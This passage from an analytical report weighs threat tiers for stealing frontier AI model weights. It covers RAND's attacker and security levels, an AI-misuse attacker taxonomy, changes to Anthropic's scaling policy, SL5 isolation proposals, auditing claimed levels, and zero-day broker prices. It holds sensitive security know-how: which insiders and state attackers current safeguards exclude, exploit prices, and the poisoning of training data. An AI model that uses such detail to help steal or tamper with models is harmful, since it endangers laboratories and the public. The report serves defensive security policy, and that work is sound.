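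The approach also depends on someone with the knowledge and authority to define the adversary. The American regulator draws on regular contact with intelligence and police agencies, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. A laboratory could write its own design basis threat, but without such contacts it would be guessing about foreign states. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, starts with a national assessment of physical and digital threats. Officials then select the relevant traits of possible adversaries, adjust them for policy reasons and tailor them to particular facilities. For AI, the equivalent would be a government telling each laboratory which attackers to prepare for.

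### Known flaws, new flaws and planted flaws

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, ranked attackers by how they get the flaws they use. Attackers in the lowest tiers exploit flaws that are already public, those in the middle tiers discover new ones, and those at the top create their own, for example by tampering with a product before the customer receives it.

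This is also a single scale, but it measures one trait, so it leads more directly to a defence. A defender can deal with public flaws through prompt software updates, but needs several independent layers of defence against newly discovered flaws and control over suppliers against planted ones. An attacker's budget corresponds only loosely to its place in the ranking. The cheapest zero-days sell for about $10,000 by RAND's figures, so an attacker with some money but no research skill can buy one instead of finding it. The ranking is least useful for insiders, who may not need a flaw at all.

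Organisations that exchange reports about hackers often use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format maintained by the non-profit OASIS Open. Version 2.1, as Zhang describes it, has separate fields for an attacker's type, role and sophistication. The twelve types include criminal, hacker and terrorist, the seven roles include director, sponsor and malware author, and the seven levels of sophistication run from "none" to "strategic". A gang's director might have minimal technical skill while its malware author is an expert. STIX can record both facts, whereas a RAND tier describes only what the gang's members could do together.

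Zhang objects that STIX's labels exist for sharing intelligence and don't form a graded scale for analysis. An analyst who reads "criminal, director, minimal" learns something about the attacker but very little about how strong a defence has to be. RAND cited an earlier version of STIX when listing the ways attackers differ, but still chose a single scale.

### Six traits for AI misuse

Zhang's taxonomy is the most direct attempt to describe attackers by separate traits for AI. It is a master's project from Tsinghua University about open-weight models, which anyone can download, so theft is not a concern. Before releasing such a model, a developer tests whether it would help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The results depend heavily on whom the testers imitate, because a model that is no help to a virologist might help a beginner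 a great deal.

Many of the policies Zhang surveyed refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attacker at all. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes for every attacker they consider.

| Attribute | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts existing services; runs own models; builds systems around models; alters the weights; makes breakthroughs |
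| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | Uninformed; aware; educated; skilled; authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster; a small informal group; a group with defined roles; an organisation with central command; an institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available; restricted or institutional; self-controlled; large-scale |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
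| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Zhang derived the attributes using a published method for building taxonomies. The researcher first decides what the classification is about, in this case the capacities that help someone do harm with AI. The researcher then proposes attributes and levels and revises them until nothing more needs to change. Zhang took the attributes from four sources: RAND's tiers, another RAND report on AI and biology, a study of deterring weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's "Cyber Kill Chain", which divides a cyberattack into seven stages.

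The money levels come mainly from records of what attackers spent. A study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than Zhang's $50,000 boundary. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. For time, Zhang combined data on how long terrorists spent planning with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. These measure different phases of an attack, as Zhang acknowledges, so the time levels are less reliable than their exact boundaries suggest.

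Zhang's taxonomy borrows from RAND's tiers and doesn't criticise them. It draws on them especially for organisation, money and time, and its money levels share most of RAND's boundaries. Zhang complains that work of this kind is scattered, tied to particular fields and usually done in passing for some other purpose. But the argument for describing attackers by separate attributes also counts against ranking them on a single scale, as two invented attackers illustrate.

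Zhang considers two attackers broadly similar in overall capability. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for several months, with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, rented infrastructure and a plan that lasts less than a week. For the microbiologist, Zhang would have experts test whether the model helps them plan. For the group, Zhang would test whether the model fills gaps in the group's knowledge over several sessions. A developer who described both as a "moderately capable actor" might run the wrong test.

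Assigning the attributes takes some care, though. Zhang puts the microbiologist at the second level of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer services, which is the first level. If Zhang, who created the taxonomy, can be off by a level, two companies will sometimes classify the same attacker differently.

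The taxonomy would also need changes before a laboratory could use it to plan against theft. It includes inside access only as one example within the "restricted or institutional" level of infrastructure, though such access may be a thief's greatest advantage. It omits motive because it covers only capacities. Its top levels are also too broad to distinguish between state operations. An operation with 150 people, $15 million and eight months gets the same top ratings for organisation, money and time as one with 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years. RAND's scale separates these much better, since the first is only slightly larger than OC4 and the second is at the limit of OC5.

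### Two attackers in one tier

OC3 is a good test of the objection to a single scale. The tier includes both a disgruntled engineer with a valid login and no budget, and a foreign gang of ten with $1 million, several months and no contacts at the laboratory.

The gang has to break in, so a laboratory can hinder it by installing updates very quickly, filtering email and reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach. These measures don't hinder the engineer, who already has access. To guard against the engineer, the laboratory needs a second person to approve sensitive actions, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and a programme for spotting employees who may be turning against it. A laboratory that prepared only for the gang could meet a high standard of security and still lose its weights to the engineer.

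RAND accepts that the measures against gangs and insiders only partly overlap. It grouped the two because robust protection against either requires a comparable level of investment, and its benchmark for SL3 includes the measures for both. The overlap is also larger than one might expect. A gang that has stolen an employee's login appears on the system much as an insider would, so controls on insiders limit what the gang can do.

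RAND's more general answer is that readers can start from the nearest tier and adapt it. A laboratory that fears only remote gangs could lower OC3's score for direct physical access from 3 to 1 and postpone the matching protections until it plans for OC4, knowingly accepting some risk from its own staff. It would then, in effect, be describing attackers by separate traits, starting from the tier's scores.

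RAND also argues that companies and policymakers need a shared vocabulary, and five tiers are easy to learn. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, many of which can't be ranked against each other. The microbiologist has more time and knowledge than the gang of five, but the gang has more money, people and equipment. If a rule required protection "at least up to" one of them, it would be unclear whether the rule also covered the other.

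Zhang also wants a common vocabulary, but thinks it can have more terms if everyone fills in the same list. Developers would publish complete profiles, outside auditors would check that the developers' tests matched those profiles, and a public register would record the results. Zhang cites six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct, whose ratings correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measure different attributes. This is a good argument for agreeing on a list, but it doesn't show that six attributes work better than five tiers.

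RAND's approach has a further advantage for setting requirements. Each tier is a set of ceilings, and an attacker who is stronger in some traits than others fits into the first tier whose ceilings are all high enough. Magic's student, with modest skill and $1 million, falls within every OC3 ceiling. A laboratory that plans for OC3 covers the student, though it may pay for some protection that this attacker would never test. A single scale used this way mostly leads to wasted effort and only occasionally to a missed attacker. The risk of missing one is greater if a planner picks the tier by budget alone, because the planner would then class an engineer with $500 and a valid login as an amateur.

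## Which tier laboratories should plan for

Whether a laboratory should prepare for an OC4 or OC5 operation depends on the drawbacks of strong protection as well as on what the attackers can do. Strong protection costs money and slows research, and some of it takes years to build. Many AI companies have policies that raise protection in steps as their models become more dangerous. A group of security specialists wants laboratories to start preparing for OC5 now, whatever their current models can do. Sceptics doubt that any system could withstand an OC5 operation and still let people do useful work.

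### Raising protection in steps

Anthropic set the pattern for the stepwise approach in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined these levels itself, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

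The usual argument for raising security in steps is that protection should match the danger. A model that can barely help a criminal doesn't need the strictest security. Steps can also push a company to act, because it can't release the next model until the safeguards are ready. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) said that this had worked up to ASL-3, which it brought into force in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

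Anthropic outlined its planned ASL-3 security controls in October 2024. Staff would get access to model weights only temporarily, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, and decoys, including fake weights, would expose intruders.

The company also listed attackers whom ASL-3 does not have to stop. At first it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It declared ASL-3 active the same month, so a critic could suspect that it had fitted the standard to its existing protections. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

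In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI for promising less in the policies they had in force in 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not cover criminal gangs or insiders. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

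On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that SL4 moved from the first category to the second. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in December, keeps the two categories and includes three thresholds that involve stolen weights.

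| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, so that individuals and fairly small teams do not become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4, against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers |
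| Replace the company's entire research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | "Moonshot" research projects on security, and central logs of AI development that AI searches for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, against attackers who may have the backing of top-tier states, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The last recommendation is weaker than it sounds because RAND designed SL4 to defend against OC4 operations. A leading state that made the theft a top priority would be running an OC5 operation, and a model that can replace a whole research staff is an obvious candidate for that priority. Anthropic does say that security should match the strongest plausible attackers, but a laboratory that aimed only for SL4 might be planning for one tier too low.

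In Anthropic's view, the tier also depends on politics. Companies and states that accept a credible safety regime for the whole industry would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If every leading state joined such a regime, the strongest remaining thief might be a criminal gang, and SL3 might be enough. Without one, a laboratory has to assume that the strongest states may try to steal its model.

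Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that one company can't keep the overall risk low. It argues that if it stopped to build better defences, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argues that one company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements, and quotes RAND's 2024 verdict that SL5 is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They think it is better for Anthropic to be open about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not honour, and they note that it did not weaken any existing protection. The old promise was also softer than many readers thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, and the company had never clearly defined ASL-4. The biggest change is that Anthropic now starts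 from weaker protection and will raise it if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strong protection and could lower it if others lagged.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The report found that the largest AI companies, not just Anthropic, had weakened key commitments. The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

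A more basic difficulty with stepwise policies is that someone has to notice when a model reaches the next step. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real participants took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means expensive security or a pause.

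Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure that it needed them. A company can do this when the safeguards take months to install, but the approach doesn't help much if they require a new building or a new kind of chip.

### Preparing for OC5 years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025 within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, bases its plan on these long lead times. It wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding that they need it. A laboratory would prepare the slow parts now and accept the inconvenience only when a model justified it. Laboratories could still raise protection in steps, provided that they begin work on the top step well before any model requires it.

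The Task Force's preliminary standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on security measures that a laboratory can't add at short notice. It assumes the target is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Such a laboratory would have more to protect than its weights, so the standard also covers research software, material that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison), and a model's outputs (which a rival could use to copy its abilities).

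Thiergart and colleagues would put all this work on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights would sit in even more restricted "enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if every other defence failed. To move more data between enclaves than the limit allowed, staff would have to carry it on encrypted disks. Two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect the links between buildings, so a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the traffic.

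The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms used to handle secret intelligence. They would have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding to block the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. An owner can add some of this to an existing data centre, but it is much easier to design it in from the start.

Chips are harder, because laboratories don't design most of the ones they use. The standard calls for AI chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on a protected part of the host computer's main processor, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Existing chips also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data.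 New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers well before then.

Laboratories could need SL5 before the Task Force's target date if either of two forecasts cited by Thiergart and colleagues is right. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come too late for the start of automated AI research.

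Nevo thinks laboratories won't reach that level of security without the government. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in an AI system to exploit in a future war, and the company's profits don't suffer in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. Anthropic used much the same argument to explain why it would no longer promise SL4 on its own. Nevo concludes that the government should pay for the missing security measures and perhaps require companies to use them.

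The proposal is a national effort of two to three years, led from the White House. Government agencies would develop tamper-resistant hardware, help screen staff and share threat intelligence. They would start with small pilot data centres that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them with companies. Nevo argues that this would not in itself slow AI development, since nobody would have to use the new facilities until there was a reason to.

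That last claim is only partly convincing. Building the option needn't slow a laboratory down, but using it would, so a laboratory in a close race might put off using it for as long as it could. The Task Force's six months would then begin only when the laboratory was willing to accept the slowdown, which might be after a thief had become interested.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would keep the most important components very simple and prove mathematically that they behave as specified. RAND judges that such centres can be built today with proven technology, and recommends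 starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

This is a big change from RAND's view in 2024. The narrower task probably explains much of the difference. A centre that only runs a finished model can keep its software fixed and admit very few people, while researchers training a new one change their code all the time. RAND says the limits on connections, software and access make the centres unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory could protect one finished model this way and still have its next one on a much less secure research network.

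### Whether a usable system can withstand OC5

People who disagree about whether SL5 is achievable may have different standards of success in mind. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, one side defined success as an 80 to 90 percent chance of withstanding a state's top-priority effort for two years. The other side considered that standard unattainable.

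The 80 to 90 percent standard is stricter than anything in RAND's scale. RAND treats an attack vector as infeasible if one operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success with it. The forum's standard allows the attacker a chance of 10 to 20 percent in total, by every route together, for two whole years. (A model that stays valuable for longer than two years would face a higher total risk.)

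RAND's definition of SL5 gives no percentage. RAND says only that such a system could plausibly thwart most OC5 operations, a more cautious claim than it makes for SL4. A system that stopped six out of ten such operations would count as stopping "most" of them but would clearly fail the forum's test. One can therefore believe that SL5 is achievable and still agree with the forum's sceptic. Thiergart and colleagues also describe SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" these attackers.

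The Task Force's draft contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Its designers are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help and legal powers. They also don't know whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state. If none can, laboratories could no longer train one model across several distant sites in the usual way. The draft's speculative alternative is for staff to carry the updates between sites on disks once a day. The biggest gap may be in screening the data that enters the isolated network, because a laboratory constantly brings in new data, some of which could contain hidden attacks on its AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that closing the gap will take breakthroughs.

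Anthropic's safety roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals, included studying isolated networks in phases. After initial discussions, Anthropic was "skeptical" that they were feasible within the next one to two years, although it still planned to complete the first phase. The Task Force's draft, which centres on an isolated network, acknowledges several Anthropic employees, including the deputy head of security, but notes that being listed does not imply endorsement. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so its view is closer to Anthropic's than it seems. But Anthropic thinks powerful AI may be developed within those same one to two years, so isolation could prove feasible and still arrive too late.

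How much of this counts against SL5 depends on what "usable" means. A company that sells access to its best model over the internet can't keep that model on a network without outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues reply that a company would earn more from using a model that can do AI research internally than from selling access to it. If that is right, isolating the model would cost the company much less than it would today. If it is wrong, a laboratory would have to keep a second copy of the model somewhere less secure, or give up the sales. Nevo, who favours trying to reach SL5, agrees that no existing facility or security plan lets a laboratory make full use of a leading model while defending it against OC5.

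Laboratories would still have reason to defend against OC5 even if the forum's sceptic is right about 80 to 90 percent. Defences that stop half of all top-priority operations would force a state to spend far more on each theft, and even the strongest states can attempt few operations on that scale. The same defences would probably stop nearly all weaker attackers. The sceptic's view is a stronger objection to a rule that a company must reach SL5 before it trains a certain model, because that rule amounts to a ban if nobody can reach SL5. Some people would welcome a ban on models that nobody can protect, but a company that adopted the rule alone would drop out of the race, and Anthropic rewrote its policy partly to avoid that.

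### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level, the companies could probably keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

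Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thinks they need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can reach, though this might slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do much more and the government should require it.

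Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews. According to Faisal, Anthropic said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the reviewers probably understood what SL3 requires, because RAND created the scale, but they would have had to rely on public documents, interviews and other information available to outsiders. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

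*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate analysis from 2026, also places frontier companies at roughly SL3. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in a risk report published in August, described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no other leading developer met that standard either. Companies rarely gain from such admissions, so this is better evidence than a favourable self-assessment would be.

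It is much less certain whether the two companies are at SL3 or slightly below it. "Just below SL3" could mean one missing control or a dozen. A company can also run several systems with different protections, so a single level for the whole company leaves out those differences. Faisal's and Mehta's accounts don't identify the missing controls or the systems that RAND reviewed.

Incidents also provide evidence, but they are hard to translate into security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. That is a serious failure of access control. But people can reach a model without copying its weights, and even a laboratory at SL3 should expect some attacks to partly succeed. A long period without reported incidents would be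 no more conclusive, because skilled thieves try to avoid detection.

The number also refers only to weights. In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance. A spy who wanted those discoveries might need only a few pages of notes, not a model. A laboratory could reach SL4 for its weights and still keep such notes where a much weaker attacker could read them.

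### Checking a claimed level

A company assessing its own security level can inspect everything, but it benefits from a good result and may interpret the level loosely, as DeepMind does with its "generally aligned" controls. An outsider has less reason to flatter the company but may not see what matters. For example, RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. Anthropic could quickly count how many people have that ability, but a reviewer without access to its systems could only guess.

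Honest companies also misjudge their own safeguards. According to a security blogger's notes on the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. Classifiers guard against misuse, not theft, but a company that overlooked a gap in them for most of a year could also overlook one in its access controls.

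Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has published its risk assessments every few months, and independent experts must review them in certain cases. Williams and Freund found these cases narrow, because outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company has removed significant parts of the published report. A separate yearly check covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, which a company can do even if its defences are weak. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

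Some secrecy is unavoidable. Anthropic removes details of its protections from the public version of its safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full version with all of its full-time employees. This is a sensible way to keep the details from outsiders, but any insider planning a theft would already have them. An outside auditor with the full version could confirm a laboratory's security level without publishing the details. The auditor would also be worth attacking, so it would need strong security.

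An auditor's job depends on which part of RAND's scheme a rule adopts. The benchmarks are lists, so an auditor can check most items directly, such as how many people can copy the weights, how many security layers there are, and whether outgoing data has a limit. The levels are defined by results, so someone has to judge how all the protections work together to confirm that a system "can likely thwart" an OC3 operation. Mitch and colleagues found in other industries that rules of this kind need regulators who can judge each firm's plan. Few people outside the laboratories and the intelligence agencies could judge a plan for SL4 or SL5.

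Testing helps, but testers have to be about as good as the attacker they are imitating. A commercial firm can imitate a gang of ten reasonably well, but Nevo says that commercial testers can't reproduce the techniques of the most advanced states. For the higher tiers, Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military cyber agencies attack important AI systems every quarter. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' login details, and the laboratory would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

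Even these exercises would fall far short of a full OC5 operation, since no government is likely to spend close to $1 billion on testing one company. An auditor could show that each layer of an SL5 system withstands a strong team for a few weeks, but would have to infer from that how the whole system would hold up against an attacker with years to work. An SL5 certificate would therefore have to rely mostly on argument, unlike one for SL3, which could rely mostly on tests.

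## Whether a budget figure measures what an attacker can do

The "total budget" in RAND's definition of each tier covers what the attacker spends on "the specific operation", such as rented servers, travel, bribes and perhaps a software flaw bought for the purpose. It excludes what the attacker already had, because the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint list infrastructure and state resources separately.

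Two operations with $10 million each may have very different capabilities. One might belong to an intelligence agency that has collected software flaws for twenty years, and the other to a rich newcomer who has to buy everything. Both fit under OC4's ceilings, but the newcomer would be among the weakest attackers in the tier.

RAND doesn't say whether the budget includes wages. This matters most for OC4, whose 100 people have $10 million for a year, or $100,000 each. If the agency pays each of them $80,000 from this budget, $2 million is left for everything else. If it pays them from another budget, the operation can spend the whole $10 million on tools, travel and bribes.

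### Using a tool again

RAND warns against judging attacks by their price. Its example is an estimate that an attacker needs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to exploit a flaw in Google's Chrome browser and run code on a victim's computer. That may be right for an attacker who starts from nothing, but a state that already has such an exploit pays only the marginal cost of one more operation.

Each additional use still has a cost, because it might expose the flaw. The vendor would then fix it, and the state would lose it for all its other operations. If each use carries a 5 percent risk of exposure and a replacement costs $500,000, the expected cost of one use is $25,000, plus the operators' time. A gang that bought the same flaw for a single theft would pay the full $500,000, which is twenty times as much and half of OC3's budget. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but even at 20 percent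 the state's expected cost would be $100,000 per use.

A state's advantage shrinks when it has to build an attack for one target. RAND distinguishes flaws in widely used software, which a state can exploit repeatedly, from flaws in a particular target's own systems. A laboratory with the same firewall as thousands of other companies is exposed to whatever flaws states already hold for it. If a laboratory guards its weights with an interface unique to it, attackers have to research that interface from scratch and pay close to the full cost. A budget figure is therefore a better guide to the second laboratory's risk than to the first's. RAND still advises organisations with basic security to use established products rather than build their own, because their own would probably add more flaws than they removed.

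Leaked American documents give an idea of what reuse is worth. According to The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), a $652 million project called GENIE placed hidden programs, or "implants", on tens of thousands of foreign machines every year. Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* reports that the government expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from 21,252 in 2008. If $652 million was one year's cost, the United States paid under $8,000 a year for each machine it controlled, which is within an OC2 budget. Placing an implant on a foreign router achieves much less than stealing a model, though a theft could begin with one.

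Criminals and states can also reuse tools that someone else paid to develop. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole several of its tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which buys zero-days. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* reports that the judge ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million and that the company lost an estimated $35 million. The two sums aren't directly comparable, but the broker probably paid far less than the tools cost to develop.

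### What zero-days sell for

Brokers such as Operation Zero pay researchers for working attacks on zero-days and resell them, mostly to governments. Some brokers publish price lists. *Edge Under Siege*, a study of state-sponsored hacking by the security company TrendAI, collected the lists available in early 2026. The table compares the prices of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, with the last known list from Zerodium, the first company to publish a full price list. A "full chain" is a set of flaws that together give the attacker control of the device.

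| Target | Crowdfense | Zerodium (last known) | Lowest tier that could afford the Crowdfense price |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain, with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | $2 million | OC4 |
| Android phone, full chain, with no action by the victim | $5 million | $2.5 million | OC4 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | $500,000 | OC4 |
| Windows, with no action by the victim | $1 million | $1 million | OC3 |
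| Apache web server | $500,000 | $200,000 to $500,000 | OC3 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | Not listed | OC3 |

How much a budget buys depends heavily on the target's equipment. At Crowdfense's prices, $1 million would pay for ten flaws in firewalls and similar equipment, but only two-thirds of the price of one full exploit chain for Chrome. TrendAI argues that flaws in equipment at the edge of a network are underpriced for the access they give, and describes campaigns that used a single such flaw against hundreds of victims. A $100,000 flaw used against 200 victims costs $500 per victim, which even an OC1 budget would cover.

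Attackers don't always need to buy a flaw. TrendAI describes how UNC5221, a hacking group, exploited a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access equipment in March 2025, three to four weeks after Ivanti had released the fix. The group is skilled and has its own purpose-built tools for staying inside Ivanti devices, but its success depended on customers who hadn't installed the update.

The price lists are weaker evidence than their exact figures suggest. They show what brokers offer people who find flaws, and the brokers' customers presumably pay more. Crowdfense sells to institutional clients, so a criminal gang may be unable to buy from it at any price. The offers are also advertising. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits when Crowdfense seemed to offer at most $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said its rivals were probably paying more than their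 outdated lists showed.

Prices also depend on what the buyer will do with the flaw. Contest organisers and manufacturers want it fixed, while a broker's customers pay extra because it stays secret. At a 2023 hacking contest run by TrendAI's bug-buying programme, the prize for taking full control of a phone was $250,000. Apple has raised its top reward for an iPhone attack that needs no action by the victim from $1 million to $2 million. Operation Zero's offer is eighty times the contest prize, though the attacks aren't identical.

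Fixed dollar tiers also go out of date. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense offered $3 million in 2019 for an attack on an iPhone or Android phone that needed no action by the victim. It now offers $5 million or more. RAND's figure of $500,000 for a Chrome flaw matches Zerodium's last price but is a third of what Crowdfense offers. RAND's budgets have not changed since 2024, so an OC3 operation that had to buy its tools at today's prices would be weaker than the definition implies.

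### Money and labour

A budget is easier to interpret beside the amount of work it supports. RAND gives some durations only as "several days" or "years", so the table assumes five days for OC1, six weeks for OC2, six months for OC3, one year for OC4 and three years for OC5. It also assumes that a year has 250 working days, that everyone works full time and that the operation spends its whole budget.

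| Tier | People | Working days each | Person-days | Budget | Budget per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | $1,000 | $200 |
| OC2 | 1 | 30 | 30 | $10,000 | About $330 |
| OC3 (outsiders) | 10 | 125 | 1,250 | $1 million | $800 |
| OC4 | 100 | 250 | 25,000 | $10 million | $400 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 750 | 750,000 | $1 billion | About $1,330 |

Oddly, a state's OC4 operation has half as much money per person-day as a criminal gang's OC3 operation, because both tiers have $100,000 per person but the OC4 team has to make it last a year. This ordering doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If OC3's "several months" meant ten months instead of six, the gang would still have $480 per person-day, compared with $400 for OC4. OC5's figure is more sensitive to the assumed duration, and over five years it would fall to $800, the same as OC3's.

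Labour alone doesn't explain the difference between RAND's scores for OC3 and OC4, although OC4 has twenty times as much of it, which helps a lot in slow work such as studying a laboratory's staff. For access to zero-days at scale, OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 4. If an OC4 operation had to buy 50 full chains for Chrome at Crowdfense's price, it would need $75 million, more than seven times its budget. Even 50 firewall flaws would use up half the budget. The score makes sense only if the attacker already has most of the flaws or can get them without paying.

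Some states can use the law to obtain zero-days for free, while a gang would have to find or buy them. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, describes a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in China to report newly discovered zero-days quickly to the government, which then passes them to its own hackers. A gang can't buy the freedom to spend a year attacking a laboratory without fear of arrest, unless a government offers it. OC4 therefore differs from OC3 mostly in infrastructure, state powers and the number of people, and less in cash.

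### The tiers beside real spending

RAND thinks a leading state can run 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation used the tier's maximum budget and staff, the total would be $1 billion and 10,000 people. The table compares these totals with published figures.

| Published figure | Share that 100 OC4 operations would need |
|---|---|
| US defence budget for cyber operations in 2020: at least $3.7 billion | 27 percent at most |
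| US defence request for 2026: $5.4 billion | 19 percent |
| US defence request for 2027: $7.7 billion | 13 percent |
| North Korea's alleged yearly spending: $400 million to $800 million | 125 to 250 percent |
| China's hackers: more than 100,000, or more than 175,000 | 10 or 6 percent of the people, at most |

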